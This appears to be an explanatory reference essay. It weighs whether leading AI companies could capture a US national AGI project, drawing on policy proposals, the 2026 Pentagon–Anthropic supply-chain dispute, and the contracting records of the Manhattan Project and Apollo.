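# Historical Precedents in the Debate over Contractor Capture of a National AGI Project

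## Who argues from which precedent, and what capture would mean

A national AGI project would be a state-led programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive work. The United States has not launched one. If it did, it would probably hire the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they own the strongest models and employ many of the people who know how to train them. Some writers on AI policy expect the government to direct these companies roughly as it directs weapons makers. Others expect the companies to end up running the project, or at least steering it toward their own interests.

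Both camps argue from history because there is no AGI project to study. Their usual precedents are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, the NASA programme that put astronauts on the Moon. Those who fear the companies turn more often to President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex, his name for the combination of a large permanent military establishment and a large arms industry. They also cite the post-Cold War mergers that left the Pentagon with a handful of big suppliers.

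### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when the firms that a public programme pays or oversees steer its goals, terms or lifespan to their own advantage. Profit alone is not capture, since a company can earn a great deal on terms that officials chose freely and could change. Dependence is also distinct from capture, although it makes capture much easier. A government is locked in when it relies on a supplier that has become too costly or slow to replace, but it may still get what it wants if that supplier cooperates.

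Governments have some protection against capture because the state is the only buyer of most weapons, a position economists call monopsony, and a sole buyer can bargain hard. But it also needs in-house staff who can specify the work, judge it and, if necessary, redo it. Without them, an agency may control all the money and still have to rely on the contractor to tell it what it is buying.

The type of contract determines who bears the risk of a bad estimate. Suppose an agency and a firm expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a $7 million profit for the firm, but the job costs $150 million. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the firm's allowed costs plus the agreed fee, so it pays $157 million and the firm still earns $7 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $107 million, the government pays only that amount and the firm loses $43 million.

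Cost-plus contracts suit work that nobody can price beforehand, which would include much of the research toward AGI. They give the firm little reason to economise, though its fee does not grow with the overrun. Fixed-price contracts are meant to limit what the government pays, but a firm that the government cannot replace may refuse to finish without a better deal. Another safeguard is the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement, in which the state owns the plant and pays a private firm or university to run it. The state then keeps the plant if the operator leaves.

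To compare cases as different as a bomb factory and a Moon rocket, this reference puts the same five questions to each. They are its own test of capture:

1. Who set the programme's goal, and who could end it?
2. Who owned the plant and the knowledge?
3. What did the firm earn?
4. Could the government replace the firm?
5. Did the firm prolong or enlarge the programme?

Evidence that a firm prolonged a programme would be the most telling but is the hardest to find. Programmes also grow because officials and legislators want them to, and in those cases the contractor welcomes the growth but does not cause it.

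### The case for hiring the companies

The most prominent official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted the executive branch to have broad multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which moves an order to the front of suppliers' queues.

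Despite its wartime name, the plan is for the government to buy from incumbent companies. Multiyear contracts encourage companies to invest but also make it harder for a later Congress to stop the purchases. The recommendation does not specify who would own the resulting models or what the companies would earn.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described the arrangement more fully in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and he did not think it would require outright nationalisation. He thought the Pentagon might work with the AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Or the cloud providers, AI companies and government might form a joint venture, with the companies agreeing "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge their efforts.

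Aschenbrenner sees the project as a remedy for corporate power. He argues that no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because whoever controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Elected officials, courts and the military chain of command have at least been tested. But the merger he expects would replace several competing labs, any of which officials can drop, with a single consortium. Unless the government had first built up in-house competence, it would have to discipline a supplier it could not leave.

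Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that his version of the project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. He notes that private companies help make components of nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. For civilian uses, he returns to the example of Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. He expects AI companies to go their own way like this once the danger has passed. He offers this as reassurance that private markets would survive, but it also means the companies would keep knowledge the public had paid for, which bears directly on the question of ownership.

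Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they point out that each project took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or some $100 billion a year at today's scale. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one device, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. Chessen and Martell fear that a secret, centralised AGI programme would concentrate power and lose public trust. Their proposed programme would pay for AI in schools and health care, safety research, power plants and technical approaches that AI companies neglect.

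That last item would give the government some independence from the incumbents' preferred methods. Otherwise, Chessen and Martell say little about contractors. They name none of Apollo's contractors, although NASA relied on companies for most of its hardware. Opening a programme to schoolchildren and foreign journalists does not ensure that its officials can check a supplier's figures.

Most writers on AI invoke the great national projects for their speed, scale or secrecy, and pass over what happened to the firms that did the work. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasizes the Army's skill at building and guarding secret sites. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws a lesson about talent and steady research funding. Opponents do much the same. A commentary in Common Dreams uses the bomb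 project to warn about wartime secrecy and the suppression of scientists' dissent. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Chessen and Martell mention that DuPont, which built the Manhattan Project's plutonium plants, took a fee of one dollar.

### The case that the companies would take over

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, treats Boeing as a warning. In November 2024, the Biden administration had just issued a National Security Memorandum telling agencies to adopt frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Frazier objected in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024) that only a few companies could supply it. Training costs were multiplying by perhaps 2.4 each year, and Google had spent more than $100 million on its Gemini model, so smaller labs could not catch up. Faster procurement would let the leading companies exploit that advantage.

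Frazier opens by paraphrasing Eisenhower as warning of private industry "capturing" the military establishment, though Eisenhower himself spoke of a conjunction between the two. Frazier also reports that Boeing is one of only three companies competing to launch national security satellites, and that Congress has had to consider what to do if it goes bankrupt. This is good evidence of dependence, but it does not show Boeing steering policy to its advantage, and a supplier near bankruptcy has hardly prospered from its position. Frazier's remedy, to spread contracts over more AI labs, would help with both dependence and capture.

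Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal write in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that defense contracting routinely runs over budget and behind schedule, and that the government returns to the same firms anyway because it has few alternatives and has already spent so much money. A sole supplier can then demand concessions or higher prices, and it might also withhold a service over a political disagreement. Their example is Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network on which Ukraine's forces came to rely.

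They want the government to build "public AI", meaning data centers and models that it owns and its own experts run, alongside the private industry. They also want regulators to stop chip makers, cloud providers and model developers from using power in one market to dominate another. The proposal amounts to in-house competence on a large scale, and they think existing efforts fall well short of it. Citing the work of Amba Kak, a critic of such partnerships, they point out that the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing, depends on the dominant companies for much of what it provides.

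Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works in the AI infrastructure business, annotated their paper with some irritation in *A critique of the call for public AI*. His main reply on capture is that AI companies compete worldwide, unlike a utility whose customers cannot move, so one that grew complacent on government money would lose to faster rivals abroad. He also doubts that the government could hire the necessary experts at public salaries. His precedent is the Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Oak Ridge, which the contractor UT-Battelle runs and where the department has bought advanced computers from industry for decades.

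Lockwood's argument about the open market is persuasive, but a national AGI project might not be an open market. Security rules would exclude foreign suppliers, and if the American labs had merged, as Aschenbrenner expects, the project would lack the competition that Lockwood relies on. His laboratory example holds up better, because the state owns the sites and can change the operator. However, it rests on government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) terms, and AI companies own their models and rent or own their data centers.

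Others look to the defense industry after 1993, when Pentagon officials invited executives to dinner and told them to expect lasting cuts. The industry later shrank to five dominant prime contractors (firms that hold the main contract and hire the subcontractors). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) presents the dinner as a precedent for technology companies. The commentator Philipp Dubach thinks AI will consolidate faster and by another route. Dubach expects the cost of switching to become close to prohibitive once a company's software is inside classified systems and its staff have security clearances, which take 243 days on average.

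Dubach's figures in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* need some care, since he calls a $13.4 billion Pentagon AI budget larger than Anthropic's $14 billion in annualised revenue. His comparison of revenue sources is still useful. He reports that Lockheed Martin gets 92.5 percent of its revenue from government, against 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic. A company that earns so little from the state has less reason to prolong a programme for the money. It can also afford to turn down government work, which few defense firms can, so the government would lose much of the bargaining power it has as a sole buyer.

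### Doubts about the whole comparison

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worry less about firms steering the state than about the two merging. They argue that every AGI project will work closely with Washington, but that fewer projects would mean tighter integration because officials' attention is limited and "there's only one President". A single project would also have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and the public would have fewer sources of advanced AI.

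Hadshar and Davidson consider rules that would stop a national AGI project from making money, lobbying or investing in media companies. These rules are safeguards against capture, though they are not called that. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the rules would bind a project that had already become very powerful, and their best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising AGI development would do more harm than good. On their account, the outcome could be bad even if the government kept its contractors obedient, because nobody outside the project could check either of them.

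The nuclear comparison has drawn more criticism as AI has advanced. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, observed in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that governments had already lost the chance to monopolise AI, unlike fission during the war. The nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that only the president can order a nuclear launch, but the heads of AI companies choose when to release a powerful model. A national AGI project would take over a goal that the companies had set for themselves years earlier, whereas the state chose the Manhattan Project's goal before it hired anyone.

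In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the economic historian Adam Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Tooze thinks stopping AI would be different, given the debt and share prices that now depend on it. Neither of them estimates the size of the effect. If they are right, officials would have a reason to keep an AGI project going even if no company lobbied for it, and that financial pressure would be hard to tell apart from capture.

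### The bargaining position in 2026

The government already does a good deal of business with the AI companies. Contract records that Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Companies also take part in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The White House has likened the programme to the Manhattan Project. In a Caixin column, *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"*, Tooze (2026) called that comparison sanitised, arguing that this technology came out of search engines and advertising.

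The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has been the clearest test of who can dictate terms. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

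Hegseth also warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government make companies put its orders first. Instead, on March 3, he declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from department systems within 180 days.

That spring, the Pentagon made agreements to use other companies' models on classified networks. By September, 90 percent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to its technology chief (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Dubach's near-prohibitive switching costs had not materialised, at least while several companies offered comparable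 models.

Lockwood had asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld something from the government over policy, and said he could not picture a successful one doing so. Anthropic comes close to being an example. It kept selling Claude but refused to allow two uses of it, and it lost the business. This is hard to call capture, since the company gave up revenue and failed to change the government's terms. But it did show that an AI company can hold out against its customer, which a firm dependent on defense contracts could scarcely afford to do.

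The courts have split over the government's response. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to a CNN report that CDR Salamander (2026) quotes in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. She accepted that the military has wide latitude in choosing its suppliers. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the military considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The judges were describing a problem of ownership, since a company that keeps control of its model can change it after the government has come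 to rely on it.

By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still buy from Anthropic's competitors, but it would find it harder to forbid its other contractors to use Claude in their military work.

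## Manhattan Project contractors in the historical record

The Army built the atomic bomb largely through private companies. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Union Carbide ran the K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric took over Hanford when DuPont left in 1946. All three worked on government sites under contracts that repaid their costs, and their later atomic work provides a long peacetime record to compare with the war years.

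### What the evidence is worth

The fullest source is the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, a 36-volume internal Army account that the department has put online with the classified passages removed. *The New World* (1962), by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, is the official history written for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the project in 1947. The Department of Energy still recommends it as the best reference work on the subject. The Army's Office of the Chief of Military History published its own volume in 1985. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wrote a memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025) reprints the memoir's passages on DuPont's contract. The companies' side is less well documented. The Carbide Retiree Corps'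 *A History of Union Carbide Corporation* was written by retired employees who did not speak for the company.

Most of the evidence about the Manhattan Project's contractors comes from participants or from historians working through their papers. DuPont's managers knew that later generations would read about their role. They documented how reluctantly they had joined, sent Groves corrections to his draft of the project's history, and insisted that the history say they had not joined for the money. Historians can check the contract terms, but they have to rely more on the participants' word about motives.

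A single wartime case can show that the government once held a large firm to strict terms and still obtained the plutonium it needed, but not how often that approach would work or whether the firm complied because of the contract or because of the war.

### How DuPont came to work for a dollar

The Army had first chosen Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, to build the plutonium reactors. The University of Chicago physicists who were designing them thought the firm too inexperienced, and Groves came to agree. He preferred DuPont because it designed, built and operated its own chemical plants. One company could do the whole job, which also meant fewer outsiders would learn the secret.

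DuPont did not want to work on the Manhattan Project. The company knew chemistry but had never worked with radioactivity. It had also sold explosives in the First World War. In 1934, when critics were calling arms makers "merchants of death", a Senate committee under Gerald Nye questioned DuPont's executives about wartime profits. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's short history, the company was still sensitive about its public image in 1942.

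DuPont joined the project gradually. In October 1942 it agreed to design a small chemical separation plant without being told what the plant was for. In November its engineers spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no fatal obstacle. Groves then needed an independent comparison of plutonium with the other routes to a bomb, and three of the five people on the review committee were DuPont employees. The sources disagree about how that happened. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the government, DuPont and the university drew up together, says DuPont suggested the review. The Energy Department's account says Groves put the three men on the committee to entice the company further into the project.

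Staff from DuPont, a prospective contractor, formed a majority of the panel that advised on whether to build what the company would be hired to build. A modern inspector general would object, but DuPont seems to have had an interest in the panel advising against the project, since it was still looking for reasons to decline.

Groves told DuPont's executives that Germany might be close to a bomb, that fear of retaliation was the only defense against one, and that success could save tens of thousands of American lives, according to a passage from his memoir reprinted by Isegoria. Crawford Greenewalt, the chemist who would manage DuPont's side of the design, later recalled that with the president's assurance "it became a question of patriotic duty", according to the Nuclear Museum. DuPont signed a preliminary contract on December 21, 1942.

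DuPont's Manhattan Project contract was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with a fee of one dollar. The company's president, Walter Carpenter, had asked for no fee, but the lawyers included the dollar because a contract needed a fee. He also wanted no patent rights, so inventions went to the government. The company could leave nine months after the war ended.

DuPont bargained harder over risk. Ordinary insurance was impossible because an underwriter would have had to know what it was covering and tell its reinsurers. The government therefore accepted liability for the hazards, and President Roosevelt initialled a letter approving the arrangement. The government also reimbursed part of the company's general overhead and let DuPont keep its employees on company salaries, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government paid for similar work. DuPont gave up any profit on the plant, which cost about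 $350 million, but made sure that it could not lose money.

Accounts differ on when the government paid DuPont the dollar that was its entire fee for Hanford. Groves wrote that the government paid it soon after Japan's surrender. Auditors then objected that the contract had not run its full term and asked for 33 cents back, which amused the company's officers and would have left DuPont with 67 cents. But TIME's *how to make a buck*, published in 1950, reports that the government paid only the month before, because closing the contract had taken so long. Both could be true if the 1950 payment was a final settlement, though neither account mentions the other payment.

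### Where DuPont had power

On paper, DuPont had little freedom. Under the 1943 memorandum, the company recommended the main features of the plant, the university had to agree to each major technical decision, and the government gave final approval. The Army's contracting officer cut the number of reactors from four to three after DuPont calculated how quickly each option could produce the plutonium the military wanted. The government lacked the expertise to check a reactor design itself, so it paid a second contractor, the university, to check DuPont's work.

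In practice the engineers gained control as the schedule tightened. Greenewalt and his colleagues settled one part of the design after another so that work on the rest could proceed. They moved the pilot reactor from a forest near Chicago to Tennessee for safety, although Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, had declared the first site safe. They also gave each reactor several hundred more fuel tubes than the physicists thought it needed.

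When the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, the reaction soon died out because a fission product, xenon-135, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Only more fuel could overcome this, and the reactor reached its full 250 megawatts in February 1945 with 2,002 of its 2,004 tubes loaded. Without the extra tubes, which the physicists had opposed, Hanford could not have run as designed.

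Eugene Wigner, who led the Chicago group that designed the water-cooled reactor, saw DuPont's growing control as a takeover. He accused the company of trying to monopolise the new industry, wasting months before it accepted water cooling, and stalling work on an alternative heavy-water reactor. He offered to resign. Compton replied that he knew the beliefs behind Wigner's hostility to be false.

Groves had a committee hear both sides in August 1943. Greenewalt and his colleague Roger Williams testified that they would "object strenuously" to taking essential research effort away from the existing design. The committee praised DuPont but proposed that a different contractor build two heavy-water reactors as insurance. Groves approved only a small experimental heavy-water reactor, much as DuPont had advised.

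This is the best evidence of contractor influence at Hanford. DuPont argued against developing the main rival to its own design, and the official in charge agreed. But DuPont could not profit from the outcome, and its advice kept the programme smaller. It also resisted a request to make polonium, which the bombs needed as a trigger, arguing that new tasks would complicate its work at Hanford, but the Army got the polonium anyway. The Army kept control of the plant's purpose, though DuPont often prevailed on technical questions.

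### Union Carbide and the ordinary fee

The K-25 plant separated the rare fissionable form of uranium from the common one by pumping a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The Army divided the work among several firms, so no company controlled the whole job the way DuPont did at Hanford. Kellex, a subsidiary created for the job, designed the plant; J.A. Jones did most of the construction; and a Union Carbide subsidiary operated it. The Manhattan District counted 96 suppliers of major equipment.

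Union Carbide took a normal fee, usually given as $75,000 a month, rising to $96,000 when it also ran an extension called K-27. A year's fee at the first rate was $900,000, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $512 million the plant had cost by the end of 1945. The fee was modest, but comfortable for a company that put up none of the capital and carried little of the risk.

In early 1945 Union Carbide also took over Columbia University's laboratory, where much of the research on gaseous diffusion had been done. The Manhattan District dates the transfer to February 1, while the government's 1945 Smyth Report, which Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion* reproduces, dates it to March 1. In 1947 the company replaced Tennessee Eastman at Y-12, Oak Ridge's other large enrichment plant, and in 1948 it took on the site's research laboratory.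 It was then running the three main installations at Oak Ridge, and it stayed until 1984, when Martin Marietta succeeded it.

The government let Union Carbide accumulate these contracts because the company was already there and seemed competent, and each new contract made it harder to replace. But the government owned the plants, and most of the workforce stayed on when the operator changed, so Oak Ridge's knowledge did not leave with Union Carbide.

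### After the war

Groves and the secretary of war both urged Carpenter to keep DuPont at Hanford. He agreed only to a short extension, and DuPont left in the autumn of 1946. The government was in a weak position because Congress was still arguing over who should control atomic energy and the reactors were swelling with use. Groves considered Monsanto too small and turned to General Electric.

General Electric negotiated better terms than DuPont had. It asked for full repayment of its costs, protection against liability, and the right to withdraw if it found the coming atomic energy law unacceptable. The government also agreed to fund what became the Knolls laboratory, which the company would run near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York. The laboratory began with research on nuclear power, a field the company hoped to enter. Taxpayers were now funding a contractor's preparation for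 a future commercial market, which DuPont had been careful not to request.

By early 1947 the AEC's commissioners doubted that General Electric was supervising Hanford well. That spring President Truman learned that the country had no atomic weapon ready for use. A second change of operator would have risked further delay, and the company remained at Hanford in some capacity until 1968. This looks more like lock-in than capture, since the government still decided how much plutonium it wanted, but it happened within a year of General Electric taking over Hanford.

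DuPont returned in 1950 to build and run the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which would supply material for the hydrogen bomb. It took the job for another one-dollar fee, with the government again covering its costs and keeping the patents, according to TIME. The Justice Department was then pursuing three antitrust suits against DuPont, which gave the company a further reason to avoid any sign of profiteering. The plant's five reactors used heavy water, a technology DuPont had been unwilling to rush in 1943. The company ran the site until 1989.

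The Manhattan Project contracts made the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement permanent. The armed services had used something similar for armor plate and gun forgings, but had run many of their own arsenals. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a monopoly on fissionable material, but the new agency had only a small staff to exercise it, and only one of its five commissioners had a technical background in the field. The AEC kept the contractors and gave its local offices wide discretion. The Energy Department later inherited this system.

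The weakness of that system was oversight. In 1990 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the department's contracting on its list of programmes at high risk of waste and abuse, citing a record of inadequate management and supervision of contractors. Parts of the department's contracting were still on the list more than thirty years later. Competition was also rare for a long time. The University of California had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory since 1943 and did not have to compete for the contract until 2005.

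Weak oversight of contractors could have severe consequences. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs, and in 1992 its former operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The federal government had owned the plant throughout, but its officials had not watched Rockwell closely enough.

### The five questions

| Question | DuPont at Hanford, 1942–46 | Union Carbide at Oak Ridge, 1943–84 | General Electric at Hanford, 1946–68 |
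|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal, and who could end it? | The Army; DuPont could leave after the war | The Army, then the AEC and its successors | The AEC, though the firm reserved a right to withdraw |
| Who owned the plant and the knowledge? | The state, including patents | The state; practical knowledge stayed with the site's workforce | The state, though the firm gained reactor experience |
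| What did the firm earn? | Costs, overhead and at most $1 | Costs and a fee, at first about $75,000 a month | Costs, and a laboratory at public expense |
| Could the government replace it? | Yes, with few candidates | Yes, but less easily as its contracts multiplied | Yes, but it stayed two decades despite early doubts |
| Did it prolong or enlarge the programme? | No; it argued for a narrower one | No clear sign | No clear sign |

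Considering Savannah River changes DuPont's answers mainly on replacement, because by the 1980s DuPont was the only operator the site had ever had. The last row is the least certain. The United States went from three plutonium reactors in 1945 to a total of fourteen, but most of that growth was due to the Soviet bomb test of 1949 and the Korean War. A contractor's private encouragement would be hard to detect when officials were demanding expansion anyway.

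### Would the same terms hold AI companies?

This history can be read as encouraging for a national AGI project. The government hired some of the largest companies in the country, gave them control of its most dangerous technology and kept ownership of nearly everything they made. DuPont's patriotism cannot fully explain why the government kept ownership, because Union Carbide and General Electric worked for decades on more ordinary commercial terms and never came to own the plants either. Aschenbrenner's observation that private firms have never been allowed to possess a finished nuclear weapon fits this record.

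On the other reading, DuPont was an exception because of the war and the Nye hearings. It had just been publicly shamed over war profits, it believed it was racing Hitler, and it had a profitable chemical business to return to. General Electric asked for more as soon as the emergency had passed. DuPont's acceptance of the same terms in 1950 counts somewhat against this view, although the Korean War had begun that summer and the company still feared for its reputation.

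The second reading explains the one-dollar fee, but the first is better supported on ownership, because the government kept title to the plants even as motives changed. It would be harder for the government to get the same ownership over AI. Plutonium had one lawful buyer, and a company that left Hanford had nothing to sell, whereas AI companies already sell their models to the public. The government could build its own data centers and claim whatever a project produced, but the companies would still hold the models and methods they had brought to it.

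AI companies also differ from DuPont in the business they could return to. DuPont could go back to nylon and paint, so it had no stake in prolonging the plutonium programme. AI companies can also afford to leave, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggested, but their other business is AI. Whatever they learned on a national project would be useful to that business, just as General Electric hoped its reactor work would be useful to its own.

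DuPont was also new to nuclear physics. In 1943 it stated, with the government's agreement, that no industrial company in the United States was known to have worked in the field. Universities had created it, and by the time DuPont arrived their work was largely publicly funded. The Army could therefore give the company the knowledge it needed and have Chicago's physicists check the results. A national AGI project would begin with much of that knowledge inside the firms it was trying to control, and the government would need to find its own equivalent of the Chicago laboratory.

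## Apollo's aerospace firms in NASA's records

NASA had its own engineers, whereas the Army had to rely on a university laboratory to check DuPont's work on plutonium. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, NASA was less than three years old, but it had inherited the laboratories of an earlier aeronautics agency and taken over Wernher von Braun's rocket team from the Army. It still bought almost all of Apollo's hardware from private companies.

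Arnold Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982) is the fullest account of how NASA handled those companies. Levine drew on agency documents and interviews, and NASA published the book with a foreword by James Webb, who ran the agency from 1961 to 1968. Levine freely criticises NASA's planning but tends to accept its reasons for hiring contractors.

### The scale of the contracting

In fiscal 1965, NASA awarded $4.1 billion to business firms, equal to nearly four-fifths of the agency's $5.25 billion authorization for the year. Apollo Explorer's online copy of *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, gives the authorization figure. About 20,000 firms took part in NASA's work at its height. By early 1966, some 420,000 people worked for the agency directly or indirectly, and about one in twelve was a civil servant.

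A few prime contractors built the main parts of the Apollo spacecraft and the Saturn V rocket. North American Aviation made the command module, which carried the astronauts, and the service module attached to it. The company also made the rocket's second stage and the engines for all three stages. Boeing built the first stage, Douglas the third, and Grumman the lunar module. The prime contractors passed on 40 to 50 percent of the money from major contracts to subcontractors, which spread the work widely. Even so, California received 42.7 percent of NASA's research and development spending between 1962 and 1969.

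### Why the Bell Report wanted a competent buyer

In April 1962, a committee under David Bell, Kennedy's budget director, reported on the government's growing use of research contractors. It defended contracting and even the profit motive, but insisted that full-time officials decide what work to do, who should do it, when, and at what cost.

An agency that cannot judge a design has to take its contractor's advice, so the contractor in effect makes the decision. Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) reprints a summary of this argument. Contractors also competed for the people agencies needed to oversee them. Bell's committee therefore wanted government laboratories to have better pay and challenging work of their own. A Defense Science Board (1962) subcommittee mostly agreed. Webb sat on Bell's committee and later said he had made sure the report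 could include the points he cared about, so the report was partly NASA's endorsement of its own methods.

NASA's contracting methods were fairly strict. Its centers planned the projects, did enough research to understand the hardware, and supervised the companies. Boards of officials scored the bids for large contracts, and the administrator chose the winner of any contract worth $5 million or more. NASA took title to inventions made under its research contracts. It also barred General Electric, which it had hired to help check Apollo's systems, from becoming a major supplier of the rockets or spacecraft.

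NASA had more trouble with costs. In 1961 most of its research contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee, and Levine thought firms had more reason to win them with a low bid than to manage them well. The agency moved to incentive contracts, in which the fee rises or falls with cost, on-time delivery or performance. It issued one in fiscal 1961 and was managing about 200 by mid-1966.

The consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton studied 15 of these incentive contracts, worth $1.5 billion, and found that the contracts improved punctuality and performance. But it saw little connection between incentives and how hard a company tried. Companies cared more about getting the next contract and, on crewed flights, about publicity. They also wanted a higher fee for taking more risk, perhaps 8 percent rather than 7.

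NASA often had no other firm to hire. Between April 1964 and December 1965, it awarded 10 of its 31 contracts worth at least $5 million without convening a board to compare bidders. When it wanted ten improved Delta rockets, it estimated that switching from McDonnell Douglas to another contractor would add $10–20 million to the cost and delay launches by 18 to 30 months.

### Nieburg's objection

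The political scientist H. L. Nieburg thought contractors were already taking over public decisions. His book *In the Name of Science* (1966) described a "contract state" in which private firms exercised government power without having to answer for it. He argued that agencies were giving up the in-house work they had used as a yardstick for contractors' prices and claims.

NASA's use of Bellcomm is an example of what worried critics like Nieburg. AT&T set up the company in March 1962, at NASA's request, to do systems engineering for Apollo headquarters. One critic charged that Bellcomm had in effect supplied the rationale for NASA's choice of route to the Moon, in which a small lander would separate from a ship in lunar orbit and later rejoin it. Levine rejects this charge because much of NASA had come to favor the route almost three months before Bellcomm had a contract.

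NASA's staffing figures are harder to dismiss as evidence of dependence on contractors. In June 1962, two months after Bell's committee reported, NASA had 23,511 employees and 3,525 contractor staff doing support work. By May 1968 the figures were 33,202 and 31,511. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, wrote at the end of 1968 that his center had been "very weak in systems engineering" and probably too dependent on Philco, IBM and TRW to run mission control.

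Gilruth wanted more in-house engineers but accepted that NASA could not have hired enough in time. Nieburg was right that the agency relied on contractors for work close to its core responsibilities. The evidence that the contractors used this position to change Apollo's goals is much weaker.

### North American Aviation and the Apollo 1 fire

Five companies or teams bid for the command module in October 1961. According to Apollo Explorer, NASA's board gave Martin 6.9 points out of 10, and North American and General Dynamics 6.6 each. The board called Martin "the outstanding source". It rated North American's experience the best of the five and its technical approach the weakest.

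Martin told its employees over the loudspeakers that the company had won the contract. A day later they learned that Webb and his two senior colleagues had picked North American, apparently because of its long record with NASA and the agency's predecessor. The administrator's right to overrule the board meant that NASA didn't have to follow a scoring formula, but it also made the choice hard to defend when the work went badly.

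NASA gave North American the Saturn V's second stage partly to avoid depending on Douglas, which was already building a hydrogen-fuelled stage. Another supplier would learn the technology, giving NASA more firms to choose from. But North American also held the spacecraft and engine contracts, so the decision left one company responsible for a large part of Apollo.

By late 1965, North American was badly behind schedule on both the Apollo spacecraft and the rocket's second stage. Major General Samuel Phillips, Apollo's programme director, took a team to investigate, and NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) records his findings. The company's cost estimate for ten second stages had more than tripled. It had rescheduled the first firing of a complete stage five times, a delay of more than a year. The spacecraft was late even though NASA had cut seven test and flight articles from the order. Phillips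 told the company's president, Leland Atwood, that he could find no "substantive basis for confidence in future performance".

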